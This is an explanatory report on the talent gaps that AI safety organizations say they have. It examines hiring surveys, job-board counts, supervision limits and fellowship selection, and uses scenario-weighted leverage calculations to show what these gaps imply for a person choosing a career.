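# Reported talent gaps in AI safety organizations and what they imply for career choice

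## What a reported talent gap is, and what leverage means

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A reported talent gap is a statement by employers, funders or career advisers that the field needs a certain kind of worker and has trouble hiring one. AI safety organizations make such statements regularly, sometimes in interviews. At the end of 2025, for example, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Other statements describe an ideal candidate. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the policy lead employers want as someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and can turn technical research into memos that officials can act on.

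Someone choosing a career will naturally read such a statement as advice to fill the gap, for example by becoming a policy lead if employers lack them. Whether they should depends partly on two things employers rarely spell out: what exactly they are missing, and how much good one more policy lead would do. The second depends in turn on how AI develops over the next several years.

### The employers

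Four kinds of employer produce most of these statements. Companies that build AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety teams, which are small compared with the staff who make the systems more powerful. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Nonprofits range from research groups and think tanks to programs that train newcomers. Many are small, and one unfilled management position can delay several other hires, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its hiring.

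Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test AI systems and advise officials. Citizenship, security clearance and degree requirements can limit whom government employers may hire. Funders employ grantmakers, who decide which projects get money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Their decisions also determine which jobs exist at the nonprofits. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

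### Four things that "gap" can mean

An employer that reports a talent gap may mean only that it has an open vacancy, such as when an AI company has advertised for a security engineer and not hired one yet. A vacancy alone is not a shortage. UKCES (2016), then the British public body for employment and skills, distinguished the two in a survey of more than 91,000 employers. Its interviewers asked whether the employer had a vacancy at the time of the call, then whether it was hard to fill for any reason. They counted a skills shortage only where the employer mentioned a lack of skilled or qualified people. A post can also be hard to fill because the hours are bad or the office is remote. Counting postings on an AI safety job board measures vacancies but doesn't show how hard they are to fill.

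Sometimes too few people apply. For example, a government institute that can hire only citizens with a security clearance may get only a handful of applicants for an attractive job, because most people in the field are ineligible.

In other cases, employers receive many applications and reject nearly all of them. This seems to happen with openings for generalists (people who run operations or programs). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal evidence that many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The same review found that most AI governance fellowships had plenty of applications, but that at least a few of them still admitted fewer people than they had room for.

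Jobs and Skills Australia's *2025 Occupation Shortage Drivers Report* (2025), which covers the Australian labor market as a whole, officially distinguishes between a thin field of applicants and an unmet bar. A training gap exists where few qualified people apply for each vacancy. A suitability gap exists where enough qualified people apply but employers do not regard them as suitable, often because they lack work experience. Because the distinction depends on the number of *qualified* applicants, an opening with three hundred keen but unqualified applicants would count as a training gap.

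AI safety has no standard qualification, so it is harder to tell whether the rejected generalists lacked ability or only the background that the employer preferred. That judgment is mostly the employer's own, and Jobs and Skills Australia warns that employers' expectations may be unrealistic. Even with a survey of over 11,000 employers and national tax records, the agency could not identify the main cause of shortage for 31 of the 103 occupational groups on its list. AI safety employers have published nothing comparable, so conclusions about the causes of their reported gaps should probably be tentative.

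An employer, funder or adviser may also have in mind a role that would help but that nobody has funded or thought to create. A grantmaker who is short of time may never assess a proposal for a new research group, so the group's jobs are never advertised. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving, quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, has written that when his team is not doing something outsiders would like, the likely reason is that it lacks the capacity to think about it. Money is not always the obstacle, since MATS Research came across large organizations that clearly had the capacity to grow but could not because of internal headcount rules. People who found new organizations fill this sort of gap indirectly by creating roles for others, as the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours observes in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. A survey built like the British one would miss these gaps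 because its first question is whether the employer has a vacancy.

Published statements rarely make clear which meaning applies. The policy lead in BlueDot's portrait is a composite of what several organizations described, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone has such a post open, has tried and failed to fill one, or would simply like to have such a person. How much it helps to train for the role depends on which is true. If few people apply, training adds a candidate the employer would not otherwise have seen. If the employer is rejecting hundreds, one more application changes nothing unless the applicant is of a different kind from the rest. If the post does not exist, the person needs to find money or persuade somebody to create it before their training is of any use.

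### Scenarios, probability and leverage

Even if a reported gap is real and its meaning is clear, how much good a person would do by filling it depends on what happens in AI.

A scenario is one way the coming years of AI could go, described by its timing, the difficulty of making AI safe, and the response of governments. People in the field call the timing a timeline, meaning the time left until AI reaches a specified level, such as doing AI research without human help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, uses three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does now, and one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to be in front, and the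 AI safety community has had about twenty more years to learn and gather resources. In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, also describes three scenarios, but his range from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades.

Each scenario has a probability and, for any given piece of work, a leverage, which is how much good that work does if the scenario turns out to be the real one. Forethought defines leverage in nearly the same way, as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a scenario, and treats the scenario's likelihood separately. Delaney makes the same distinction in *What timelines to act on* and says that people have given far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they could do most about.

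"Leverage" here means the influence a particular person has by doing particular work in a particular scenario, so the same person can have more of it in one job or scenario than in another. A new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage if AI reaches human level by 2029, which is one reason Todd thinks not everyone should plan around the earliest date.

The value of a role combines the two quantities:

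value of a role = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × leverage of the role in it)

The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Delaney recommends the same weighting in principle. His own rule of thumb is to plan for timelines somewhat shorter than the median, which he admits is a simplification.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Someone has a job advising a government on AI, and only two scenarios are possible. In the Slow scenario, AI research becomes automated after 2035, when many other advisers are at work. In the Fast scenario, it becomes automated before 2029, when hardly any other advisers are in place. One unit is the good the adviser does in the Slow scenario.

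| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fast | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Value of the role | | | 2.8 |

The Fast scenario is much less likely than the other, but it accounts for more than two thirds of the value. So someone who took this job would be right to prepare mainly for the Fast scenario.

If the leverage in the Fast scenario were 3 instead of 10, perhaps because the adviser would still be too junior for ministers to listen, that scenario would contribute 0.6, less than the Slow scenario's 0.8. The two contributions are equal when the Fast scenario's leverage is 4, because the Slow scenario is four times as likely and has a leverage of 1. Lowering the leverage can reverse a choice between jobs. A steadier job with a leverage of 2 in both scenarios has a value of 2, which is worse than the adviser's 2.8 in the table but better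 than the 1.4 after the change.

The Slow scenario in the table is a probable low-leverage scenario, meaning a likely future in which one more person's work has a small but nonzero effect on the outcome. Leverage can be low because things will go well anyway, because plenty of other people will be doing the work, or because the problem is too hard for one more person to make much difference. Life would be very different in each of these futures.

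### Lead time and replacement

A person's leverage also depends on lead time, which is the time they need before they can do useful work in a role. If a scenario plays out before they finish training, their leverage in it is close to zero, even if someone already in the role would have had a lot.

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post from Coefficient Giving's newsletter, illustrates the effect of lead time with an example. A person can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes them 40% more effective per year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only work done before then counts, the two options are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

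Because the timing is uncertain, the post then replaces the single date with researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These shares serve as the probabilities in the formula. The example assumes that the degree stops mattering after 2036, so only the earlier periods affect the comparison. Starting at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

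Then tlevin adds leverage, supposing that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work in the following eight years. The immediate start rises to 90 while the degree stays at 63, so starting immediately is now the better choice. tlevin acknowledges that the multiplier may be quite wrong, but on these figures any multiplier above 1.2 favors starting immediately. The weaker points are probably the assumed 40% benefit and the assumption that a newcomer is equally useful in every year, including the first.

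Replacement is what would happen to a post if a particular person did not take it. The employer might leave it empty or hire the next candidate. The standard example comes from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations had chosen another career, someone else would probably have performed many of them, so the surgeon's own contribution is smaller than a hundred lives saved.

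It is hard to know how much smaller, and 80,000 Hours wrote the article to retract an earlier, cruder version of the idea. If the employer would otherwise have hired nobody at that salary, the person is not replaceable. If the employer would have hired someone else, the person may still be much better than the runner-up, who is now free to do useful work elsewhere, which also counts in favor of taking the job. 80,000 Hours concluded that the size of the effect is highly uncertain and varies by case, and apologized that it may have put people off jobs in high-impact organizations. The leverage in the formula should therefore be the difference the person makes after allowing for replacement. That difference is likely to be larger where an employer has searched and found nobody good enough than where a vacancy has merely been open for a month.

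### Three explanations for what employers ask for

An employer who asks for research managers has presumably not filled in a table like the one above, but the request might still reflect what such a table would show. There are three explanations to test.

The needs employers report may reflect leverage, meaning that employers ask for the people who could do the most good in the scenarios where work makes the most difference, even if they think those scenarios are unlikely. Reported needs may instead reflect probability, meaning that employers ask for the staff they would need in the future they expect, whether or not an extra person would change much in it. Or they may reflect the employer's current size, money and plans. In that case, a manager with a grant to spend and a project to finish would ask for the same people regardless of what they believed about the future.

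Different explanations can be true of different employers, or of one employer in different years, and a request for research managers that gives no reason is consistent with any of them. The explanations differ in what should change the request. If needs depend on leverage, they should change when employers revise their view of where work makes a difference. If they depend on probability, a new forecast of AI progress should be enough to change them. If they depend on present circumstances, they should change mainly with the budget.

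## Reading the surveys and the job postings

To test these explanations, a reader first needs to know where employers' requests come from. Most reach the public through five small surveys or through counts of job advertisements.

### Whom the surveys reached

MATS Research ran two of the five surveys. The first, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), is based on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, policy experts and others, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, mostly within existing research programs. Connectors set new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and communicating.

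The second MATS survey consists of the 23 interviews from the end of 2025. John Teichman alone conducted and analyzed them, and MATS calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study."

Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organizations for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). They asked whom these leaders expected to hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. In 2026, BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to at least ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications.

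The remaining survey had a wider subject. In 2024 the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and its causes include AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. The organizers' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* lists 39 attendees, and 25 of them answered the survey. A shorter version sent to other organizations brought in seven more replies.

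| Survey | Answers | Main result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues, 2024 | 31 | Most employers put Iterators first; organizations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first | Governance organizations |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 | Too few senior researchers who can supervise others | Counts; more than a few governance interviews |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 | Hardest to find: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know AI | How many leaders named each profile |
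| BlueDot, 2026 | 10 or more | Employers want people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk | Counts; large employers |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 25 (plus 7) | Leadership and strategy rated 6.8 out of 7, the highest of any skill | AI safety hiring as a separate question |

These surveys cover technical research much better than anything else. yams and colleagues left governance organizations out of their analysis because they weren't confident that they had enough data. The 2025 interviews covered governance, but with smaller numbers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organizations as "close to zero." Someone considering policy work therefore has less information than someone considering research, even when statements about policy staff sound confident.

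An employer's size also affects what it looks for in candidates. The organizations in BlueDot's sample have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of big technology companies. BlueDot says this is why these organizations look for people who want more from a job than pay. An AI company with more money might describe its ideal candidate differently.

### What the answers mean

The ranking that yams and colleagues published puts Iterators ahead of Amplifiers at AI companies, but many interviewees had answered in numbers of people. A typical reply, according to yams, was 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an extra Iterator would be worth more to these companies than an extra Amplifier.

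A member of Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies the inner workings of AI models) objected to the ranking in the comments, because the team considered managers its most important hire. yams replied that both could be true, because one new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. An employer can therefore need far more Iterators than managers but gain more from each manager. yams roughly estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the employer could not have hired those employees otherwise.

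For someone choosing a career, the value of one more person in a role matters more than the number of people employers want to hire. The published ranking mostly reflects the number employers want. It is still useful, since a role with 50 places is easier to get into than a role with one, but a reader who takes it as a ranking of importance could end up in the wrong job.

Surveys of existing employers also tend to miss a need for new ones. Another commenter said that asking current organizations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small research groups formed around one Connector's idea and are looking for people to help carry it out. They would have little use for a second Connector, even if the field would benefit from another ten groups. yams acknowledged the point and added that the team had deliberately said little about founding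 new organizations.

Employers' forecasts deserve more caution than their statements about the present. In 2024 few organizations showed much interest in Connectors, and interviewees disagreed about future needs. By the end of 2025, most of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Employers may have changed their minds, or MATS may have talked to different employers. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS said it had not expressly assessed this, but had the impression that such predictions are right in direction and subject to change. Nobody seems to have checked whether the jobs that employers foresaw in 2024 came into existence, which matters to anyone about to spend four years training for a forecast role.

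The 80,000 Hours newsletter that lists the four profiles gives no counts, so readers cannot tell whether three of the 38 leaders mentioned Mandarin or twenty did. The profiles also differ in how easily a person can acquire them. Someone can gain policy experience in a few years and become a good chief of staff with practice, but European citizenship is mostly a matter of birth, so that item is useful mainly to Europeans who already work on AI.

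The surveys disagree somewhat about how much experience is enough. Several leaders who answered 80,000 Hours thought one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could get someone hired outside technical research. BlueDot's hiring managers stressed people who can "hit the ground running," though they accepted a few impressive projects in place of years of employment. This may be because the two groups had different jobs in mind. The 80,000 Hours newsletter is meant to encourage job hunters, while BlueDot was describing people who would lead a function.

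The Meta Coordination Forum result is the weakest guide to AI safety jobs, although its figures look the most exact. Rethink Priorities asked attendees to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills "across the EA movement" over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. But respondents thought on average that 26.8% of the movement's resources should go to work on AI, so most of them were presumably not thinking mainly about AI safety employers. The organizers had also chosen attendees with particular attention to decisions about the movement's brand and funding. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and several said their answers might change with more thought.

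Four of the five surveys come from organizations with something to offer their readers. In its article, BlueDot names lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and then recommends its own course. 80,000 Hours directs readers to its job board. MATS trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of its reports. None of this shows that the findings are wrong. The main MATS finding is a little awkward for MATS, which produces mostly junior researchers and reports that the field lacks senior ones to supervise them. That awkwardness probably makes the finding more believable than BlueDot's claim about context.

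Leaving aside the forum, the surveys have one broad finding in common, that employers struggle to find people who can work without supervision or organize the work of others. Together they contain about a hundred answers, but these shouldn't be treated as independent, because the field is small and the same leaders may have answered two or three times. None of the four published a list of respondents, so outsiders can't check.

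### What employers advertise

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because paying for a post shows more commitment than saying one is needed. The largest count covers 3,654 postings in AI safety and security on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026. The analyst counted the skill tags that the board's staff attach to each posting. A posting can have several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

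Research appears in 43% of postings, policy in 24.4%, software engineering in 20.7%, operations in 19.2%, information security in 18.7% and management in 14%. Outreach appears in 6.9%, and law and finance in 1.2% each. The operations figure is somewhat too high because the board filed strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to about 15%. Many jobs need a combination, most often research and policy, which appear together in 11.3% of all postings.

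These averages conceal large differences between employers.

| Group of postings | Number | Most common skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public sector | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
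| Leadership roles, all employers | 349 | Management 52.4%, operations 35.5%, policy 33.8% |

The six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) posted 314 of the 683 information security jobs on the board, or 46%. Only about 12% of all other employers' postings are tagged information security. A security engineer who would not want to work at any of the six therefore has a much smaller market than the total suggests.

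The public-sector row also needs careful reading, because the UK's AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the 386 postings and hires differently from the rest of government. Of the institute's postings, 54.4% have the research tag and 39.1% have the policy tag. Among the 171 postings from other public bodies, about 40% have the research tag and about 75% have the policy tag. Only 11.7% of those 171 call for software engineering, compared with 33% at the institute. These figures suggest that an engineer who wants to work on AI safety in government would find most of the openings at the institute.

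Research appears in just 8.6% of the leadership postings, but leaders in AI safety may still need a research background. The analyst warned against reading too much into the figure, because the tags record only the main skills for a job. The study also counts a job as leadership only if the title contains a word such as "Chief," "Head," "Director" or "Founder," so it includes a chief of staff but not a "research lead" or "research manager." The 8.6% therefore describes the people who run organizations reasonably well, but gives very little information about those who run research teams.

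More than half of the postings fall outside the four employer types. Those types cover at most 1,700 postings, and the remaining postings, at least 1,954, come from organizations the analyst did not classify, many of them small companies. The analyst first tried to sort employers with an AI model, but it labeled many private companies as nonprofits, so the analyst switched to simple rules based on names and a hand-picked list of nonprofits. The breakdown is probably accurate for the six AI companies and less complete for other employers.

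AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) instead uses vacancies taken directly from employers' own hiring systems. It found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% were open to beginners, meaning the title included a word like "intern" or "junior," or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title.

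The 6% is only about four of the 69 jobs, so one employer taking on a handful of interns could double it. Nearly half of the jobs fall into neither group, mostly because their titles don't indicate seniority. If half of those were open to beginners, the accessible share would be about 30%. Only 11 of the advertisements state a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum is four. AIS Hiring Snapshot found a similar share of early-career jobs on Anthropic's public board and suggests that the pattern extends across the field. But most of Anthropic's jobs are not in safety, so the similarity might only show that technology employers in general advertise few junior jobs.

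A count taken on a single day also exaggerates the share of jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers hire ten junior and ten senior people a year, and that a junior post stays open for one month and a senior post for six. On an average day there are 10 × 1/12 = 0.8 junior posts open and 10 × 6/12 = 5 senior ones, so senior jobs make up 86% of the openings but only half of the hires. The skew toward senior titles in June 2026 could mean that employers want mainly senior people, or that they want both and fill the junior posts quickly, and a beginner's situation would be very different in each case.

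The most widely reported figure comes from LinkedIn. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told a conference at the end of September 2026 that job postings related to AI safety had grown by 91% in a year, according to *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that the category includes technical research, reducing risks, policymaking and building safeguards into products. Exame gives the example of someone who checks whether a chatbot reveals confidential information, so a bank employee who tests the bank's customer-service chatbot might well count as an AI safety worker.

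Counts of AI jobs in general have the same problem. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) warn in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that the usual methods can overestimate the number of AI workers because they don't separate people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs and workers whose tasks AI may change. The 91% may likewise combine the small labor market this reader cares about with a much larger one. It is also a growth rate, so postings could have risen from 1,000 to 1,910 or from 10,000 to 19,100.

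LinkedIn reported faster growth for some other AI jobs over the same period, including 226% for staff who install AI systems at customers' sites. AI safety postings may simply have grown along with the rest of the industry. The AI safety figure is fair evidence that companies are advertising more work under that name, but it cannot show whether AI safety nonprofits and government institutes are hiring more people, or whether anyone is finding it hard to hire.

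### Why none of these measures a shortage

A job advertisement shows that a vacancy exists, but not that it is hard to fill. Suppose two employers each advertise one job. For the first, 300 people apply, twelve of them could do the job, and the employer hires one after six weeks. For the second, 40 people apply and only one could do the job. That person turns down the offer, and nine months later the job is still vacant. Each job adds one to a count of postings. If the second employer advertises again after six months, the count may rise by one, but it may also rise if the first employer creates another job because its new hire is doing so well.

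The same applies to comparisons between skills. Research appears on more than twice as many postings as information security, but there could still be a surplus of researchers and a shortage of security engineers. That depends on how many suitable people there are for each, which none of the counts measures.

Many jobs never appear in the counts because some employers fill posts in closed rounds. The analyst behind the job-board study expected senior and leadership positions to be heavily underrepresented for this reason. In interviews, employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Employers who rely on such evidence may have little reason to advertise.

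AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that, because much senior hiring is never posted, its figures if anything understate how hard it is for beginners to get in. That seems right for the number of jobs, but the omission could distort estimates of shortages in either direction. If employers advertise senior posts only after failing to fill them through friends, the advertised posts are the difficult ones to fill, but if employers give their most difficult searches to recruiters, the advertised posts are relatively easy.

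80,000 Hours lists only jobs that its staff consider valuable, so a rise in security postings on its job board could mean that companies created more security jobs or that the staff came to think more highly of them. The hiring snapshot doesn't filter jobs this way, but it covers only employers that publish vacancies in a machine-readable form. In June 2026, its sample included just eight such employers.

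Finally, a few sources supply most of the evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that its section on grantmakers relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving staff, and that all its other sections rely heavily on MATS and its co-leader Ryan Kidd. The same analyst wrote both that review and the job-board study. When an adviser, a newsletter and a forum post all report that the field lacks research managers, they may be repeating one set of interviews. Readers can check by tracing each statement back to whoever asked the employers.

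Even the size of the field is uncertain. The review found no high-quality estimate since 2023 of how many people work on AI safety. Without a current total, nobody can calculate the vacancy rate, a basic measure in labor economics of the share of jobs unfilled at a given time.

### What would measure one

Four kinds of data would be much more informative. Employers already have most of them, but none of the five surveys published any for AI safety jobs.

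Time to fill is the number of days between opening a post and a candidate's acceptance. If security engineers took nine months to hire and policy analysts took two, that would be good evidence that the two markets differ. But hiring can also be slow because employers are cautious. Some of the employers MATS interviewed want to observe candidates for longer before deciding, and found even three-month fellowships too short to identify truly independent researchers. Such employers would take a long time to fill a post even with plenty of good applicants. The comparison should therefore be between roles at the same employer, or between one year and the next.

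An outsider could estimate time to fill without the employers' cooperation. The average time a role stays open, in months, is roughly the number of roles open on a typical day divided by the number added each month. If the eight organizations in the June snapshot usually have 69 roles open and add 23 a month (the second number is invented), the average role stays open for three months. Someone who saved the listings every week could do this separately for senior and junior roles, which would help show which reading of the snapshot is correct. Some doubt would remain, since employers also take down listings when they lose funding or change their plans.

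The number of applicants per post has become a poor measure of available talent, and the number of qualified applicants is more informative. In an October 1, 2026 release announcing a new recruiting tool, LinkedIn says that worldwide hiring is 30% below its pre-pandemic level and that each applicant sends 30% more applications. If the number of job seekers had stayed the same, these two changes alone would raise applications per hire by 86% (1.3 divided by 0.7), even if no more qualified people applied. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports Shapero's view that it has also become harder to know who can do the job. These figures describe the whole labor market, and LinkedIn sells a product meant to solve the problem. Still, hundreds of applications for an AI safety job should no longer be surprising, and they do not show that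 the field has a surplus of qualified people.

To count qualified applicants, an employer would need to write down what "qualified" means before reading the applications. Otherwise the standard can rise when many people apply and fall when few do. AI safety employers also trust recommendations from people they know and discount the rest. One complained to MATS that every professor describes their students as brilliant. Some applicants may be able to do the job but have no way to prove it to this employer. In their applications, they would look exactly like people who lack the ability, but a work trial or a reference from a researcher the employer knows would help them more than another year of study.

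The number of refused offers would show how often an employer found a suitable candidate but failed to hire them. If those candidates took better-paid jobs elsewhere, the employer is short of people who will work for the salary it offers, and the skill itself may be common. This seems quite likely for the small organizations that BlueDot interviewed. Someone willing to accept their salaries could then be very valuable to them without having unusual talents.

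To detect a shortage, economists would usually check whether pay is rising relative to pay for similar work, because employers who cannot fill posts tend to offer more. Segye Ilbo reports that Anthropic was advertising $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, and that OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a researcher working on protections against extreme risks. These salaries are very high, but AI companies pay many of their technical staff well. To tell whether safety researchers have become scarcer, we would need advertisements for the same jobs from a year or two earlier, and for other research jobs over the same period. Pay is also a poor test for nonprofits and government institutes. An employer with a fixed grant or a civil-service pay scale may be unable to raise its offer however badly it needs someone, so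 flat pay there is no evidence against a shortage.

The Meta Coordination Forum survey comes closest to a direct measure. Rethink Priorities asked how much money an employer would need to receive to be as happy hiring its second choice as its first, and how much to be as happy leaving the post empty. The averages were $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior post, and $455,278 and $1,450,000 for a senior one. In both cases, hiring the second choice instead of the first costs the employer about a third as much as hiring nobody.

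That ratio helps in thinking about replacement. It suggests that a successful candidate should claim perhaps a third of the job's value if the employer would otherwise have hired a runner-up, and all of it if there was no one else the employer would hire. But the ratio is fragile, because answers to the same question often differed by a factor of a hundred or more, some respondents found the questions too difficult, and a few very large valuations can dominate an average. The respondents ran organizations in effective altruism generally, so the ratio might be different for an AI company's security team.

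A post might also stay empty because a candidate is worth only about as much to the organization as hiring them would cost. The median respondent valued a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be about what it costs an organization to hire someone. An employer in that position could reasonably hire nobody, even with a competent runner-up available. The post would look like a talent gap from the outside, but another applicant of the same standard would not fill it.

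## Technical researchers and the managers who supervise them

Employers in technical AI safety research may leave a post empty because nobody has time to supervise the new hire. Beginners need guidance from experienced researchers, who are scarce and already busy. After its interviews at the end of 2025, MATS used this to explain why employers report a shortage of senior people while turning away able applicants, most of whom are junior.

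### The supervision limit

A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so the number of senior researchers limits how many juniors an employer can take on, even if it has money for more. MATS warns that hiring beyond this supervision limit risks overwhelming existing staff.

An employer at capacity cares a great deal about how much guidance each new hire will need. Suppose a senior researcher can spend ten hours a week guiding others (an invented figure).

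| | Beginner | Independent candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance needed per week | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Research produced per person | 1 unit | 1.2 units |
| People one senior researcher can guide | 2 | 5 |
| Total research produced | 2 units | 6 units |

The independent candidate is only 20% more productive than the beginner, but a team of such people produces three times as much under the same senior researcher. The employer would therefore be right to turn down a good beginner and keep looking. This assumes that the employer can pay five salaries. If it can afford only one hire, the better candidate adds 1.2 units instead of 1, which is probably not worth a wait of many months. The supervision limit therefore matters most to employers with plenty of money.

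A CV doesn't show how many hours of guidance somebody will need, and a manager who guesses too low can supervise fewer people. If a supposedly independent hire needs five hours a week instead of two, the extra three hours would have been enough to guide one and a half other people. According to MATS, this is why employers trust their own experience of a candidate, or a colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some employers suggested four-week trials purely to assess candidates, which would let them see four or five times as many people, although each would finish less research.

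Because senior researchers can supervise only so many juniors, one more able beginner does not increase the number of beginners who get jobs. If 200 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors at a time, and each junior needs supervision for two years, there are 600 places, of which 300 come free each year. Whether 500 or 1,500 good people apply, 300 get in. Someone who wins a place adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have had it, while one more senior researcher adds three places. Beginners also add places once they are experienced enough to supervise others, but that takes years and would help little if AI research were automated first.

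MATS gives no figure for how many juniors one person can guide, and this limit does not seem to hold back every organization. yams and colleagues began the 2024 MATS survey to check the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations, and even there skill with people often mattered more than high-level insight. Smaller organizations usually had founders or advisers with plenty of ideas. Headcount rules held back some large employers instead.

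### What the fellowship numbers show

Most new researchers try to enter the field through a fellowship, a program in which they spend weeks or months on a project under a mentor. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Yet 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish a fellowship in 2026. The acceptance rates come from the analyst's own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared in spring 2026, so outsiders could not check them.

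Many people can finish these programs despite the low acceptance rates, partly because there are many programs and the same people apply to several. If someone applies to ten programs that each accept 3% of applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The decisions aren't independent, because the strength of the person's application affects all of them. But a good applicant who applies widely has a much better than 3% chance of getting at least one offer.

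MATS is somewhat less selective than that. About 2,200 people applied to be fellows in its summer 2026 program (MATS, 2026). AI models graded the first two stages, about 600 applicants advanced to the mentors, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers.

The same analysis found that applications to earlier programs explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to the later ratings. In 2024, yams and colleagues had written that, of two people with the same score on this test, the faster one was the stronger experimental researcher. The analyst now recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

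Low figures like these are partly explained by the fact that only people who got in receive ratings. Similarly, height predicts little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because all of them are tall. Mentors were hardly ever interested in the applicants with the lowest overall scores, so the process seems to identify the weakest applications. It is much less reliable at telling good applications apart, so a capable person shouldn't conclude much from one rejection.

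In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization improved an applicant's chance of being chosen more than any other kind of reference. But it was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and most of that relation disappeared after accounting for the rest of the application. MATS cautions against reading too much into this small sample, and an employer learns less from a named referee than from a long talk with a trusted colleague. Still, such references may do more to get people selected than to identify who will do well.

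Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, despite having so many applicants. Mentors may prefer an empty place to a fellow who would take up too much of their time, in which case the supervision limit applies to fellowships as well as jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programs may also overlook good applicants. Some receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each. If that is the main reason for the empty places, better selection could fill some of them without more mentors.

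Less is known about what happens to fellows afterwards. MATS reports that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organizations in the field. If every program did as well, the 2026 fellows alone would supply 1,600 to 2,000 new workers. The analyst thinks the rate for other programs could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones. MATS is also well known, which presumably helps its alumni find jobs.

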